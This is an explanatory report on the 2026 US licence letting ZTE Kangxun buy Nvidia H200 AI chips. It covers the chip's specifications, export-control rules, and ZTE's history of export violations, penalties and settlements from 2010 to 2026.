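# The US approval for ZTE to buy Nvidia H200 chips (July 2026)

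## The chip, the company and the licence

On 14 July 2026 Reuters, citing documents and two unnamed sources, reported that the United States had cleared ZTE Kangxun Telecom, a unit of the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, to buy the H200, a chip that the American firm Nvidia sells for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. The story ran in the Hindustan Times as *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* (2026) and in Hong Kong's The Standard. The unit is one of three Chinese firms whose clearance was not previously public. ZTE stands out among the buyers because US authorities had punished it less than ten years earlier for breaking export law.

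A US licence permits the seller to ship a controlled product to a named buyer on stated conditions. For an H200 to reach a ZTE data centre, ZTE still has to order it, Nvidia has to accept the conditions, and the Chinese government has to let the chip into the country, which was uncertain in mid-2026. When Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, none of them had received any chips. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. On the day of the ZTE story in July, he told a congressional committee that H200 shipments to China had begun but that the number was "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026). He did not name ZTE as a recipient.

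### What the chip does

An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training means running data through the model and adjusting the weights a little at a time until its output improves. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the weights, unchanged, to turn a question into an answer. Both consist mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, over and over. An AI chip can do far more of these steps at once than the general-purpose processor in a laptop.

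How useful a chip is for this depends mainly on how fast it calculates and how fast it moves data in and out of its memory. Chris McGuire treats these as the two critical variables in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Training needs plenty of both, but for inference the second, memory bandwidth, often matters more.

Nvidia lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. It also lists a computing speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that developers have arranged in a regular pattern. Without sparsity, the speed is half that. Lenovo Press, which publishes technical guides to Lenovo's servers, lists both figures, 990 and 1,979. US export law uses the lower one.

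Bandwidth matters so much for inference because the chip has to read every one of a model's weights to produce each new fragment of text. A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. At 4.8 terabytes per second, the H200 can read that about 69 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 69 fragments a second, however fast the chip does the arithmetic. Operators increase total output by serving many users on each pass, which takes spare memory. In Nvidia's own comparison on Llama 2 70B, a model of this size, the older H100 handled 8 requests at a time and the H200 handled 32, and the H200's total output was 1.9 times as high. The two chips use the same processor, so the H200's advantage comes from its memory, which is nearly twice as large and 1.4 times as fast.

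The number of chips a licence covers matters at least as much as which chip it names. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips to build the biggest models. It also noted that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its computing power for research, not for training or serving the models it released.

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and first shipped in 2024. It is more powerful than the H20, another Hopper chip, which Nvidia deliberately slowed down so that it could sell it in China under the US limits of the time. Blackwell chips are more powerful than either. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a 2025 study by Khan, Burga and colleagues for the think tank Institute for Progress, puts a Blackwell chip at 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a Hopper at 1,979 trillion, which makes the Blackwell about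 two and a half times as fast. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot do, and this is faster still but introduces more errors.

The gap is narrower per dollar. Khan and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that, for training with 8-bit numbers, the H200 delivers about 70 percent of the performance per dollar of the B300, the flagship Blackwell chip. At the time, they knew of no leading developer that trained large models in 4-bit arithmetic. Once developers do, the estimate will overstate the H200's relative value.

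### Total processing performance

Chips that calculate in different number formats are awkward to compare, so US export rules reduce each one to a single figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

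MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Manufacturers conventionally count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes the 2, and "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, their totals are added. The speed must be the one without sparsity, and if a chip works in several formats, the highest result counts.

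At 16 bits, the H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second, half of Nvidia's headline figure, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. Multiplying by bit length is meant to stop a manufacturer from making a chip look weaker or stronger by quoting a different format. The results do not match for every format, so the rule takes the highest value. On the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing, the H200 reaches only 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288.

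The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Multiplying 148 by the 16-bit length gives 2,368. A chart in *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), from the Japanese bank MUFG, shows the same results rounded to 15,800 for the H200 and 2,400 for the H20.

| | H20 | H200 | H200 relative to H20 |
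|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 1.2 times |
| 16-bit speed without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989.5 | 6.7 times |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 times |

Khan and colleagues call the H200 "almost 6x as powerful" as the H20, while McGuire says it is over six times as powerful, which is closer to the calculated ratio. The bandwidth row matters as much as the TPP row, and the two chips differ much less there. On the 70-gigabyte model above, the H20 could read through the weights 57 times a second and the H200 69 times. Khan and colleagues accept that the H20 is highly competitive for its price in some inference work. The H200 mainly adds the ability to train models.

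In the 2025 version of the control list, the strictest category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of silicon, is high enough. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A second, less strict category starts at 2,400, or at 1,600 for denser chips. Nvidia designed the H20 around these thresholds, and its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400.

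### ZTE

ZTE is one of China's largest telecommunications companies. It makes network equipment for phone carriers in China and many other countries, as well as phones and other connected devices. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200 AI chips* reports that the company has also moved into cloud computing and AI, where it would use H200s. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and its largest shareholder is Zhongxingxin, a holding company in which state-owned aerospace enterprises have large stakes.

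### How a licence works

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it list controlled goods and require a licence to export them. It can also control re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. Otherwise, a chip could leave US control as soon as its first buyer resold it.

Nvidia holds the export licence because the exporter applies for it. ZTE is a licensed buyer under it, although headlines have described ZTE as "getting a licence". The computer maker Lenovo told Reuters that it was one of several companies with approval to sell H200s in China "as part of Nvidia's export license", as reported in Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*. Buyers could purchase from Nvidia directly or from one of these distributors.

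Because the licence belongs to the seller, the seller must also agree to its terms, which can delay a sale. In early February 2026 the US government was willing to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy H200s, and had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve the licence. Nvidia had still not accepted the conditions, according to a Reuters source in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), so ByteDance could not yet buy the chips. One sticking point was the wording of the government's requirement to vet customers, which was meant to keep the chips from China's military.

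A licence application for AI chips has to state the combined TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. BIS and other government agencies then review the application, and the outcome depends heavily on which policy they start from. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts against set conditions, and can still refuse it.

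On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports from the United States to buyers in China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter must meet conditions on supply, testing and security. The H200 is below both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. It meets the TPP limit only because the calculation excludes sparsity. Nvidia's headline 16-bit speed includes it, and multiplying that speed by 16 would give 31,664, far over the limit. The Blackwell chip in Khan and colleagues' comparison has a TPP of 40,000 even without sparsity, so it still faces a presumption of denial.

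BIS expected the change to bring 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. That seems right, and it means that a count of refusals under the old policy would understate how much trade it had blocked.

These review policies apply to products and destinations, but BIS can also restrict individual companies. Nobody may send controlled US goods to an organisation on its Entity List without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Officials can add a company without a conviction if they consider its activities a threat to US security or foreign policy. A denial order goes further, barring a company from any trade in goods subject to US export rules, so suppliers must stop dealing with it in those goods. BIS typically uses denial orders to punish violations. It can also suspend an order, so that the ban takes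 effect only if the company breaks the order's terms.

Either measure could block an H200 sale, no matter how far the chip falls below the ceilings, because Nvidia must certify in its application that the restrictions on particular users do not prohibit the transaction. ZTE had been subject to both measures by 2018.

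## How ZTE broke US export law and was punished, 2010 to 2018

The US measures against ZTE arose from two contracts the company signed in late 2010 to build telephone networks in Iran. The US embargo on Iran covered American products even after they had left the United States, so a Chinese company needed a US licence to send an American server to Tehran. ZTE made such shipments without a licence for about six years, with one long pause. It also sent equipment with American parts to North Korea, lied to investigators and destroyed evidence.

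The most detailed account is a charging letter that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached to its March 2017 *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*. (Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation is ZTE's full name.) When ZTE settled, it admitted every allegation in the letter and promised not to deny any of them in public, so its later silence is not evidence that they are true. But much of the letter relies on ZTE's internal papers, and its main facts are hard to doubt.

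### Two networks in Iran

The first customer was Rightel, a mobile operator that an Iranian state-owned investment fund had set up. In November 2010 ZTE agreed to supply, build and run its network and to provide 85 percent of the financing. A month later, Rightel placed its first purchase order, for about $165 million. The second customer was the Telecommunications Company of Iran (TCI), the country's largest internet provider. Its majority owner was a consortium under the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The TCI contract had a stated value of $130.2 million and included a surveillance function.

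Between January 2010 and January 2016, ZTE shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. The goods were a small part of the contracts' value, but the networks could not work without the American routers, processors and databases. BIS concluded that the Iranian customers would not have signed without these parts. ZTE's dependence on American parts also helps explain why losing them in 2018 hurt the company so much.

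ZTE wanted to buy these parts without being linked to Iran. A team called the "YL Front Line", after the company's code for Iran, first planned to use Beijing 8 Star, a firm that two ZTE employees had formed in 2009. The firm would buy and ship the American goods, appearing independent while ZTE staffed and controlled it. But Beijing 8 Star had no credit record or business reputation, even in China, and other companies refused to deal with it.

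ZTE then turned to ZTE Kangxun, the unit that Reuters named in 2026 as a licensed buyer. Kangxun acted as purchasing agent for the American goods but did not ship them to Iran, an arrangement ZTE called the "partial isolation effect". The parent company, ZTE Corporation, shipped the more sensitive items because it thought customs officers were less likely to stop its containers than Beijing 8 Star's, and Beijing 8 Star was to carry the rest. Beijing 8 Star soon had further problems, after which ZTE Corporation typically shipped the American goods itself.

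Staff packed American items between foreign ones in case an inspector opened a container, and kept ZTE's markings off the packing lists. They also left the American items off the customs declarations, but the U.S. Department of Justice noted that the packing lists inside the shipments still included them.

### The internal papers

ZTE put much of this in writing. In a "highly confidential" memorandum from October 2010, it listed the US embargo among the main risks of the Iranian projects and told employees to order recognisable American brands in batches, under other clients' names.

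A longer paper from 2011, "Proposal for Import and Export Control Risk Avoidance", compared two ways of hiding the trade. In the "semi-detached" model, ZTE would deal openly with Iranian customers, but apparently only in goods that US rules did not control. In the "completely detached" model, extra intermediary companies would stand between ZTE and Iran so that no trade between the two was visible. The paper warned that ZTE was not properly following even the semi-detached model. ZTE had taken over Beijing 8 Star's part of the contracts and was exporting controlled goods to Iran directly, which would "easily lead to the U.S. Government's notice and investigation".

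ZTE's legal department drafted another report that year, and four senior executives, including the chief executive, signed it around the start of September. The report accurately warned that breaking US law could lead to large fines, prison for senior managers, and a blacklisting that would cut ZTE off from American products. After signing it, ZTE's leadership could not plausibly say that it had misunderstood the rules. The executives responded with a plan to organise the business better, which assigned more than 70 named employees from over 20 departments to committees and set up an award of 400,000 renminbi (about $64,000) for completing the work.

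### Exposure and a second round

In March 2012 Reuters reported on ZTE's sales of equipment to Iran. BIS subpoenaed the company's American affiliate. ZTE slowed its shipments to Iran and suspended them in May. That summer it required employees involved in the Iranian sales to sign secrecy agreements, with a penalty of 1 million renminbi (about $150,000) for breaking them.

In the summer of 2013, ZTE executives and in-house lawyers travelled to Iran to consider resuming business there. After the trip, the lawyers, including the executive vice-president in charge of the legal department, opposed the idea, but ZTE went ahead in November after a meeting chaired by the chief executive.

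This time ZTE used an established Chinese company, which BIS calls "Chinese Company A", as its go-between. ZTE signed an agreement with the company, supposedly for sales within China. In early 2014 the go-between signed its own contracts with TCI and Rightel, worth about $95 million and $94 million. Shipments had resumed by July 2014 and continued until January 2016. ZTE changed its code for Iran from "YL" to "Qatar" and removed the names of Iranian customers, but no others, from its sales system.

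The second round seems worse than the first because ZTE already knew it was under investigation and its lawyers had advised against resuming.

### North Korea

BIS also charged ZTE over 283 shipments to North Korea between February 2010 and June 2015. ZTE built American components into telecommunications equipment and handed it to employees or agents of Korea Posts and Telecommunications, a North Korean state company, at ZTE's facilities in China. ZTE knew they would drive it across the border. The executives' 2011 report had listed North Korea among the countries for which ZTE needed American re-export licences, so BIS had good evidence that ZTE knew the law.

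The charging letter contains far less about the North Korean shipments than about Iran, and gives no total value for them. The criminal case concerned Iran, so it was BIS that punished the North Korean shipments.

### Deceiving the investigators

In a series of meetings from August 2014 to January 2016, ZTE's outside lawyers told federal agents and officials that ZTE had stopped shipping to Iran in March 2012. The lawyers did not know this was false, but the senior people at ZTE who had reviewed and approved the statements did.

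The lawyers had also brought in a forensic accounting firm to examine ZTE's records, and its findings went to the US government. In January 2016 the chief executive met four other executives and assigned one of them to keep the accountants from discovering the later shipments. ZTE formed a 13-person "Contract Data Induction Team", which deleted records of the company's post-March 2012 business with Iran from its databases. The accountants then received a falsified version of the data. The team's emails were deleted automatically every night, and each member signed a secrecy agreement with the same penalty of 1 million renminbi.

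BIS counted 96 violations in these acts of concealment. The 283 shipments to North Korea and one charge of conspiracy over Iran brought the total to 380 violations. BIS held ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun "jointly and severally liable" for all of them, so it could pursue either company for the whole penalty.

Kangxun's individual part is harder to judge. The charging letter gives it one specific role, purchasing agent, and otherwise mostly uses "ZTE" to mean both companies. The letter doesn't make clear how much Kangxun's own staff knew about the cover-up. But Kangxun's chairman signed the settlement in which both companies admitted everything, so its involvement was more than nominal.

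### The Entity List and the temporary licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put ZTE on the Entity List on 8 March 2016, before ZTE had corrected any of its false statements. The listing covered ZTE Corporation, ZTE Kangxun, Beijing 8 Star and ZTE's office in Iran, ZTE Parsian. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2016), BIS relied on the two long internal papers from 2011, which were available on its website. BIS wrote that ZTE Corporation had designated Kangxun "to purchase controlled items and provide them to a Chinese intermediary trading company", which would re-export them to Iran.

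The listing was severe on paper. It applied a presumption of denial even to ordinary goods that normally need no licence.

The full restriction on ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun lasted 16 days. On 24 March BIS issued a temporary general licence, which suppliers can use without applying individually. It restored the rules for selling to the two companies that had applied before the listing. The law firm Goodwin's *U.S. Commerce Department Expected to Temporarily Lift Sanctions* (2016) gave the licence's end date as 30 June 2016, but by the time of the 2017 settlement the relief was due to run until 27 March 2017, according to another law firm, WSGR.

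Even so, the listing may have achieved its purpose. The threat of losing American components brought ZTE to negotiate, according to a summary of the case in the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*. The timing is consistent with this account, since ZTE's lawyers told the government on 6 April 2016, four weeks after the listing, that the company's earlier statements had been false.

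BIS's handling of the matter also had a weakness. It granted the first temporary licence almost two weeks before that admission, while ZTE was still hiding the later shipments. BIS later wrote that ZTE's evasive conduct had helped the company regain American supplies.

### The guilty plea and the $1.19 billion penalty

In March 2017 ZTE Corporation pleaded guilty in a federal court in Texas to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement. It accepted three years of corporate probation with an independent monitor. A law-firm note on JD Supra says ZTE Kangxun pleaded guilty too, but the BIS order describes the plea agreement as between ZTE Corporation and the prosecutors. Kangxun was a party to the civil settlement with BIS.

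The combined penalty was a record for a US export control case, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017). Three departments shared it:

| Department | Type of penalty | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Criminal fine | $286,992,532 |
| Justice | Criminal forfeiture | $143,496,266 |
| Treasury | Civil settlement | $100,871,266 |
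| Commerce (BIS) | Civil penalty, due within 60 days | $361,000,000 |
| Commerce (BIS) | Civil penalty, suspended for seven years | $300,000,000 |
| Total | | $1,192,360,064 |

ZTE paid about $892 million, excluding the suspended part. The legal maximum for the BIS share was the greater of $289,238 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. At the fixed rate, 380 violations would come to about $110 million, so the $661 million BIS penalty makes sense only if BIS was counting transaction values, which were large in the Iranian contracts.

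On 29 March BIS removed ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun from the Entity List and added Shi Lirong, ZTE's former chief executive.

The settlement also included a denial order against both companies, which BIS suspended for seven years. ZTE had to submit six audit reports, train its staff, keep its export records accessible from the United States and answer BIS's questions truthfully. If it broke any of the conditions, BIS could collect the $300 million and activate the ban. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, said at the time that these penalties would be imposed immediately.

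### The false statements about 39 employees

ZTE had already broken the rules. In November 2016, during the negotiations, it had written to the US government about how it was disciplining the people involved in the violations. A second letter, in July 2017, said it had disciplined nine named employees. American agents had wanted to interview nearly all of the nine, and three had belonged to the team that destroyed evidence. Across the two letters, ZTE said it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees and officials.

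In February 2018 BIS asked for a status report on each employee ZTE had said it would discipline, including their pay and bonuses. ZTE admitted on 6 March that its letters to the government contained false statements. It issued the reprimands described in the first letter only about a month after BIS's request. All but one of the employees had received their bonuses for 2016, although ZTE had told the government that it would cut some of those bonuses by 30 to 50 percent.

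BIS gave notice on 13 March that it proposed to activate the suspended penalties. In its reply, ZTE asked why it would risk a $300 million fine and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters and reducing some bonuses. ZTE wanted BIS to wait until the company had finished an internal investigation.

BIS refused, and explained why in the Federal Register's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018). It reasoned that an investigation could not make ZTE's statements true, whatever the motive behind them. ZTE had also taken irrational risks before, when it kept shipping to Iran and destroying evidence while it knew that it was under investigation. BIS thought that collecting the $300 million was unlikely to make ZTE truthful, since $892 million had not. It concluded that ZTE was "incapable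 of being, or unwilling to be, a reliable and trustworthy recipient" of American goods.

BIS was plainly right that ZTE had broken the settlement, since truthfulness was a condition and ZTE admitted the false statements. It is less clear that the penalty was proportionate. ZTE (2018) argued in a public statement that it had spent over $50 million on export compliance in 2017, trained more than 65,000 employees and given the court-appointed monitor over 132,000 pages of documents. That may all be true, and the company was clearly doing more than before. But a regulator cannot check everything itself and depends on what companies tell it, and ZTE had given false information about the people who organised the earlier deception.

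### The ban of April 2018

BIS activated the denial order on 15 April 2018, to last until 13 March 2025. The order again named ZTE Corporation and "ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd.", with the same Shenzhen address for Kangxun as in the 2016 listing. Neither company could "participate in any way in any transaction involving any commodity, software or technology" that was exported from the United States and subject to its export rules. The order also forbade them to apply for a licence or use one.

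The order also barred everyone else from supplying the two companies with such goods, helping them obtain any, or repairing or maintaining American equipment they already owned. Fortune (2018) reported that ZTE bought chips from Qualcomm and optical components from Lumentum, both American companies, and needed American technology for most of its products.

On 9 May, ZTE said in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018), a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, that "the major operating activities of the Company have ceased" because of the order. It added that it still had enough cash and was talking to US officials about changing or reversing the order. Trading in its Hong Kong shares had been suspended since April.

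### President Trump steps in

Four days later, on 13 May, President Donald Trump (2018), in *Tweets of May 13, 2018*, announced that he and President Xi Jinping of China were working on a way for ZTE to "get back into business, fast". He gave the reason as "Too many jobs in China lost" and said the Commerce Department had been instructed to make this happen. Less than a month earlier, Ross had publicly called ZTE's behaviour egregious.

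The United States and China were negotiating over trade at the time, and Trump posted about those talks the same day. In *Saving ZTE Isn’t Just About Chinese Jobs*, Shen (2018) described the message as a conciliatory move to help avert a trade war, and noted that ZTE's American suppliers stood to lose business too.

BIS had presented the ban as a response to ZTE's conduct. No new facts about that conduct had emerged, but the ban had become more valuable in negotiations with Beijing. The president acted within his powers, because officials had discretion over whether to activate the order. Still, other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that governments could bargain over US export penalties.

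### The June settlement

ZTE and BIS signed a new agreement on 7 June 2018, with heavier financial terms than the 2017 one. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, where a bank holds money until certain conditions are met. If ZTE broke the agreement in the next ten years, BIS could immediately take all or part of the $400 million. With the earlier payments, the total came to $2.29 billion, according to the Commerce Department's announcement, reprinted in AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*.

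The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Superseding Settlement Agreement* gave ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun 30 days to replace their entire boards of directors and dismiss all leaders at or above the rank of senior vice-president, along with any other executive responsible for the violations or the false statements. BIS could make exceptions.

BIS would also choose a special compliance coordinator, whom ZTE had to employ for ten years at its own expense, with a staff of at least six. The coordinator would report equally to BIS and ZTE's leadership and have access to ZTE's people, records and systems. Only BIS could remove the coordinator. The agreement raised the number of audits from six to nine and required ZTE to disclose in detail how much of the company the Chinese government owned or controlled.

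Under the 2017 settlement, American officials who wanted to check how ZTE was using US goods in China had to work through an understanding with China's commerce ministry. The 2018 agreement removed that requirement for transactions after 2 March 2017. This gave BIS a stronger legal right to inspect, but American officials probably still could not carry out inspections in China if Beijing objected.

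Finally, the agreement contained a new denial order against ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun, suspended for ten years from BIS's order of 8 June 2018, until June 2028. If BIS decided that either company had broken the terms, it could activate a ten-year ban, and ZTE gave up any right to an administrative appeal. BIS could also revoke any export licence in which ZTE had an interest, a power that became relevant again once Kangxun was licensed to buy H200s.

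Ross defended the deal as a better way to control ZTE. In an interview quoted in Lightwave's *Commerce Secretary Ross confirms ZTE deal*, he said it would be "a very strong deterrent" for ZTE and for "other potential bad actors". The department argued that officials inside ZTE could detect a violation much faster than outside investigators, and that the escrowed money and the suspended ban would give the company a strong reason to comply.

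This argument has some merit. The first investigation took five years, and during it ZTE deceived its own lawyers and accountants. A coordinator with direct access to its systems would have been harder to deceive. The dismissals also addressed BIS's complaint that ZTE's leaders had sent their staff the wrong message by rewarding the people involved.

The weak point of this arrangement was the threat of another ban. BIS had said in 2017 that it would impose a ban if ZTE misbehaved, and it did so in 2018, but it had to lift the ban within three months. A second suspended ban deters ZTE only if its managers believe that a president would leave it in place once it was imposed.

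### Congress tries to restore the ban

In June, the law firm Thompson Hine (2018) asked whether Congress would block the deal. Senators from both parties tried to do so with an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have restored the penalties on ZTE. Its sponsors included Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who argued that the company was a repeat offender and a threat to national security. The Senate passed the bill with the amendment on 18 June, by 85 votes to 10.

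The House of Representatives had passed a version that restricted government purchases of ZTE equipment but did not reinstate the ban on American sales to the company. The White House opposed the Senate's provision, and negotiators from the two chambers dropped it in July. Trump signed the final law in August. It kept limits on what federal agencies and their contractors could buy from ZTE and left the settlement in place.

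ZTE paid the $1 billion in June and deposited the $400 million in July, and BIS lifted the denial order shortly afterwards, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). American companies could then supply ZTE again. The department also reported that both ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun had replaced their boards and senior leadership. In August the department (2018) announced that BIS had chosen Roscoe C. Howard Jr. as the special compliance coordinator for the two companies.

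## ZTE's standing in US law and its AI business, 2018 to 2026

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted its ban on ZTE in July 2018, it left every term of the June settlement in force, including the second, suspended denial order. That settlement was still US officials' main leverage over the company when the government cleared ZTE Kangxun to buy H200s in July 2026. A federal court also supervised ZTE for five years, until March 2022.

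### The suspended ban

The suspended ban was due to expire in June 2028, almost two years after the H200 approval became public. Unless BIS activated it before then, ZTE could buy American goods, and its suppliers needed a licence only if the product or its use required one.

Under the agreement, the Bureau of Industry and Security can choose to activate the ban if ZTE breaches any one of the listed conditions. ZTE must submit its audits on time, keep its export records accessible from the United States and leave the $400 million in escrow. It must also comply with US export law, the terms of any export licence, its 2017 guilty plea, the criminal sentence that followed, and its sanctions settlement with the Treasury.

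A new ban would last ten years from the day BIS found the breach, so a finding in early 2028 could keep the ban in place until 2038. If ZTE reaches June 2028 without such a finding, BIS waives both the ban and the $400 million penalty.

The condition about licences matters most for the H200. If Kangxun passed the chips to a user the licence did not allow, BIS could stop all of ZTE's American supplies, including the processors in its phones and ordinary servers. ZTE therefore has a stronger reason to obey the licence than a buyer with no suspended ban. But the threat ends in 2028, when an H200 delivered in 2026 would probably still be in use.

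BIS could also take the narrower step of revoking a licence. The agreement makes good conduct a condition of any licence granted to ZTE, but Nvidia holds the H200 licence, so that condition may not apply. But BIS can also revoke any licence in which ZTE has an interest, and that power seems broad enough to cover one that names a ZTE company as the buyer.

The special compliance coordinator has to report at least twice a year. The coordinator's remit includes transfers within China of goods under US export controls, so it would cover H200s that Kangxun moved to another company. ZTE cannot use attorney-client privilege to withhold compliance records from the coordinator. If the coordinator finds credible evidence of an illegal transaction that ZTE has not reported, the coordinator must promptly tell BIS.

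These arrangements have a gap. When BIS asks ZTE for information, the company may withhold anything that Chinese law protects as a state secret, although it must ask the Chinese authorities for permission to release it. In 2018 ZTE accepted that the contracts, invoices and emails it had already handed over contained no state secrets. It could be harder to say the same about records from a data centre working for a Chinese government agency.

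It is also unclear how many audits remained by July 2026. The agreement called for six yearly audits after the court's monitor had finished. If the monitor had finished after three years, as originally planned, the last audit year would have ended in March 2026. The court kept the monitor for two more years, and if this delayed the audits by the same amount, they would continue until March 2028. In each audit report, ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company is complying.

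### The court's probation and the visa case

ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 and received three years of probation. In October 2018, after ZTE admitted making false statements about disciplining its employees, Ed Kinkeade, a federal judge in Dallas, extended the probation by two years under an agreement between ZTE and the prosecutors. ZTE had promised that neither it nor its subsidiaries would commit a federal felony during the probation.

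In March 2021 a grand jury in Georgia indicted Jianjun Yu, the director of a ZTE research laboratory in New Jersey, for conspiracy to commit visa fraud. Judge Kinkeade reviewed the evidence in *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Chinese scientists had entered the country on J-1 visas, which admit people to an approved programme of teaching, study or research. Their visas required them to work at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, but door records showed that they rarely or never came to the laboratory there. They were working for ZTE, which paid for apartments near its New Jersey laboratory, more than 850 miles away. ZTE also sent money to Georgia Tech, which paid the scientists, and ZTE's parent company in China approved the spending.

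ZTE blamed the university, whose staff had filled in the visa forms. It also argued that a parent company is not responsible for what a subsidiary does. Kinkeade rejected both arguments, the second partly because ZTE's plea agreement covered its subsidiaries. On 22 March 2022, the last day of the probation, he found the allegations true. He had to find only that they were more likely true than not, a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. The charges in Georgia were still pending.

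Kinkeade could have revoked ZTE's probation but let it end, though he did not find that the company had behaved well and summed up its compliance as "sometimes". He gave ZTE credit for its new management and its compliance programmes, which had been "effectively nonexistent" when he first sentenced it. He also doubted that he could punish it further, because it had already paid the maximum fine and served the maximum five years, and the law was unsettled on whether a court could sentence a company again after that.

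The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas also recorded facts that weaken the case for the 2018 settlement. The Commerce Department had presented the replacement of ZTE's leadership as a major reform, but the outgoing executives had chosen their successors. The monitor reported that many of the dismissed executives were still involved in ZTE's subsidiaries and affiliates in 2022. The settlement barred ZTE and its affiliates from rehiring them unless BIS made an exception, so their involvement may have breached the settlement, depending on what they did there.

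The monitor raised three further concerns:

- ZTE had not introduced compliance programmes at all its subsidiaries and affiliates.
- It had not corrected inappropriate exports of controlled goods.
- The computer systems that were supposed to catch illegal exports were untested or flawed.

The Justice Department told the court that it could not prove violations on these points, and suggested that the coordinator at Commerce review them. Nobody has publicly established any violations. But the exports are the sort of conduct the suspended ban was meant to deter, and the court's monitor was no longer in place to follow up on them.

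BusinessWorld's *China's ZTE exits probation after U.S. court ruling* (2022) noted that the ruling ended the criminal case but not the agreement with the Commerce Department. The ruling arguably gave BIS grounds to activate the ban, because that agreement required ZTE to comply with its plea and sentence. Kinkeade had found that ZTE committed a felony while on probation, and that its payments in support of the scheme continued into 2019. There is no public sign that BIS punished ZTE for this. BIS may reasonably have thought that cutting off a large company over six visa applications was excessive. Still, ZTE's managers will have noticed that a formal breach did not lead to a ban.

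### Restrictions on buying from ZTE

Other American rules treat ZTE as a risky supplier. The defence law that President Trump signed in August 2018 bars federal agencies from buying ZTE's telecommunications equipment. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from contracting with companies that use such equipment as a substantial or essential part of their systems.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, designated ZTE a national-security threat in June 2020, which barred carriers from spending money from the FCC's subsidy fund on ZTE equipment. In 2021 the FCC put ZTE's equipment on its Covered List, a register of products it considers an unacceptable security risk, and in November 2022 it stopped approving new equipment from the company. Most devices that emit radio signals need this approval to be sold in the United States, so ZTE could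 no longer bring new models to the US market.

These restrictions were still in effect in 2026. In August, six weeks after the H200 approval became public, the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2026) proposed a penalty of $188,491 against ZTE and Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Such a notice is a formal accusation, and the companies can respond before the FCC decides.

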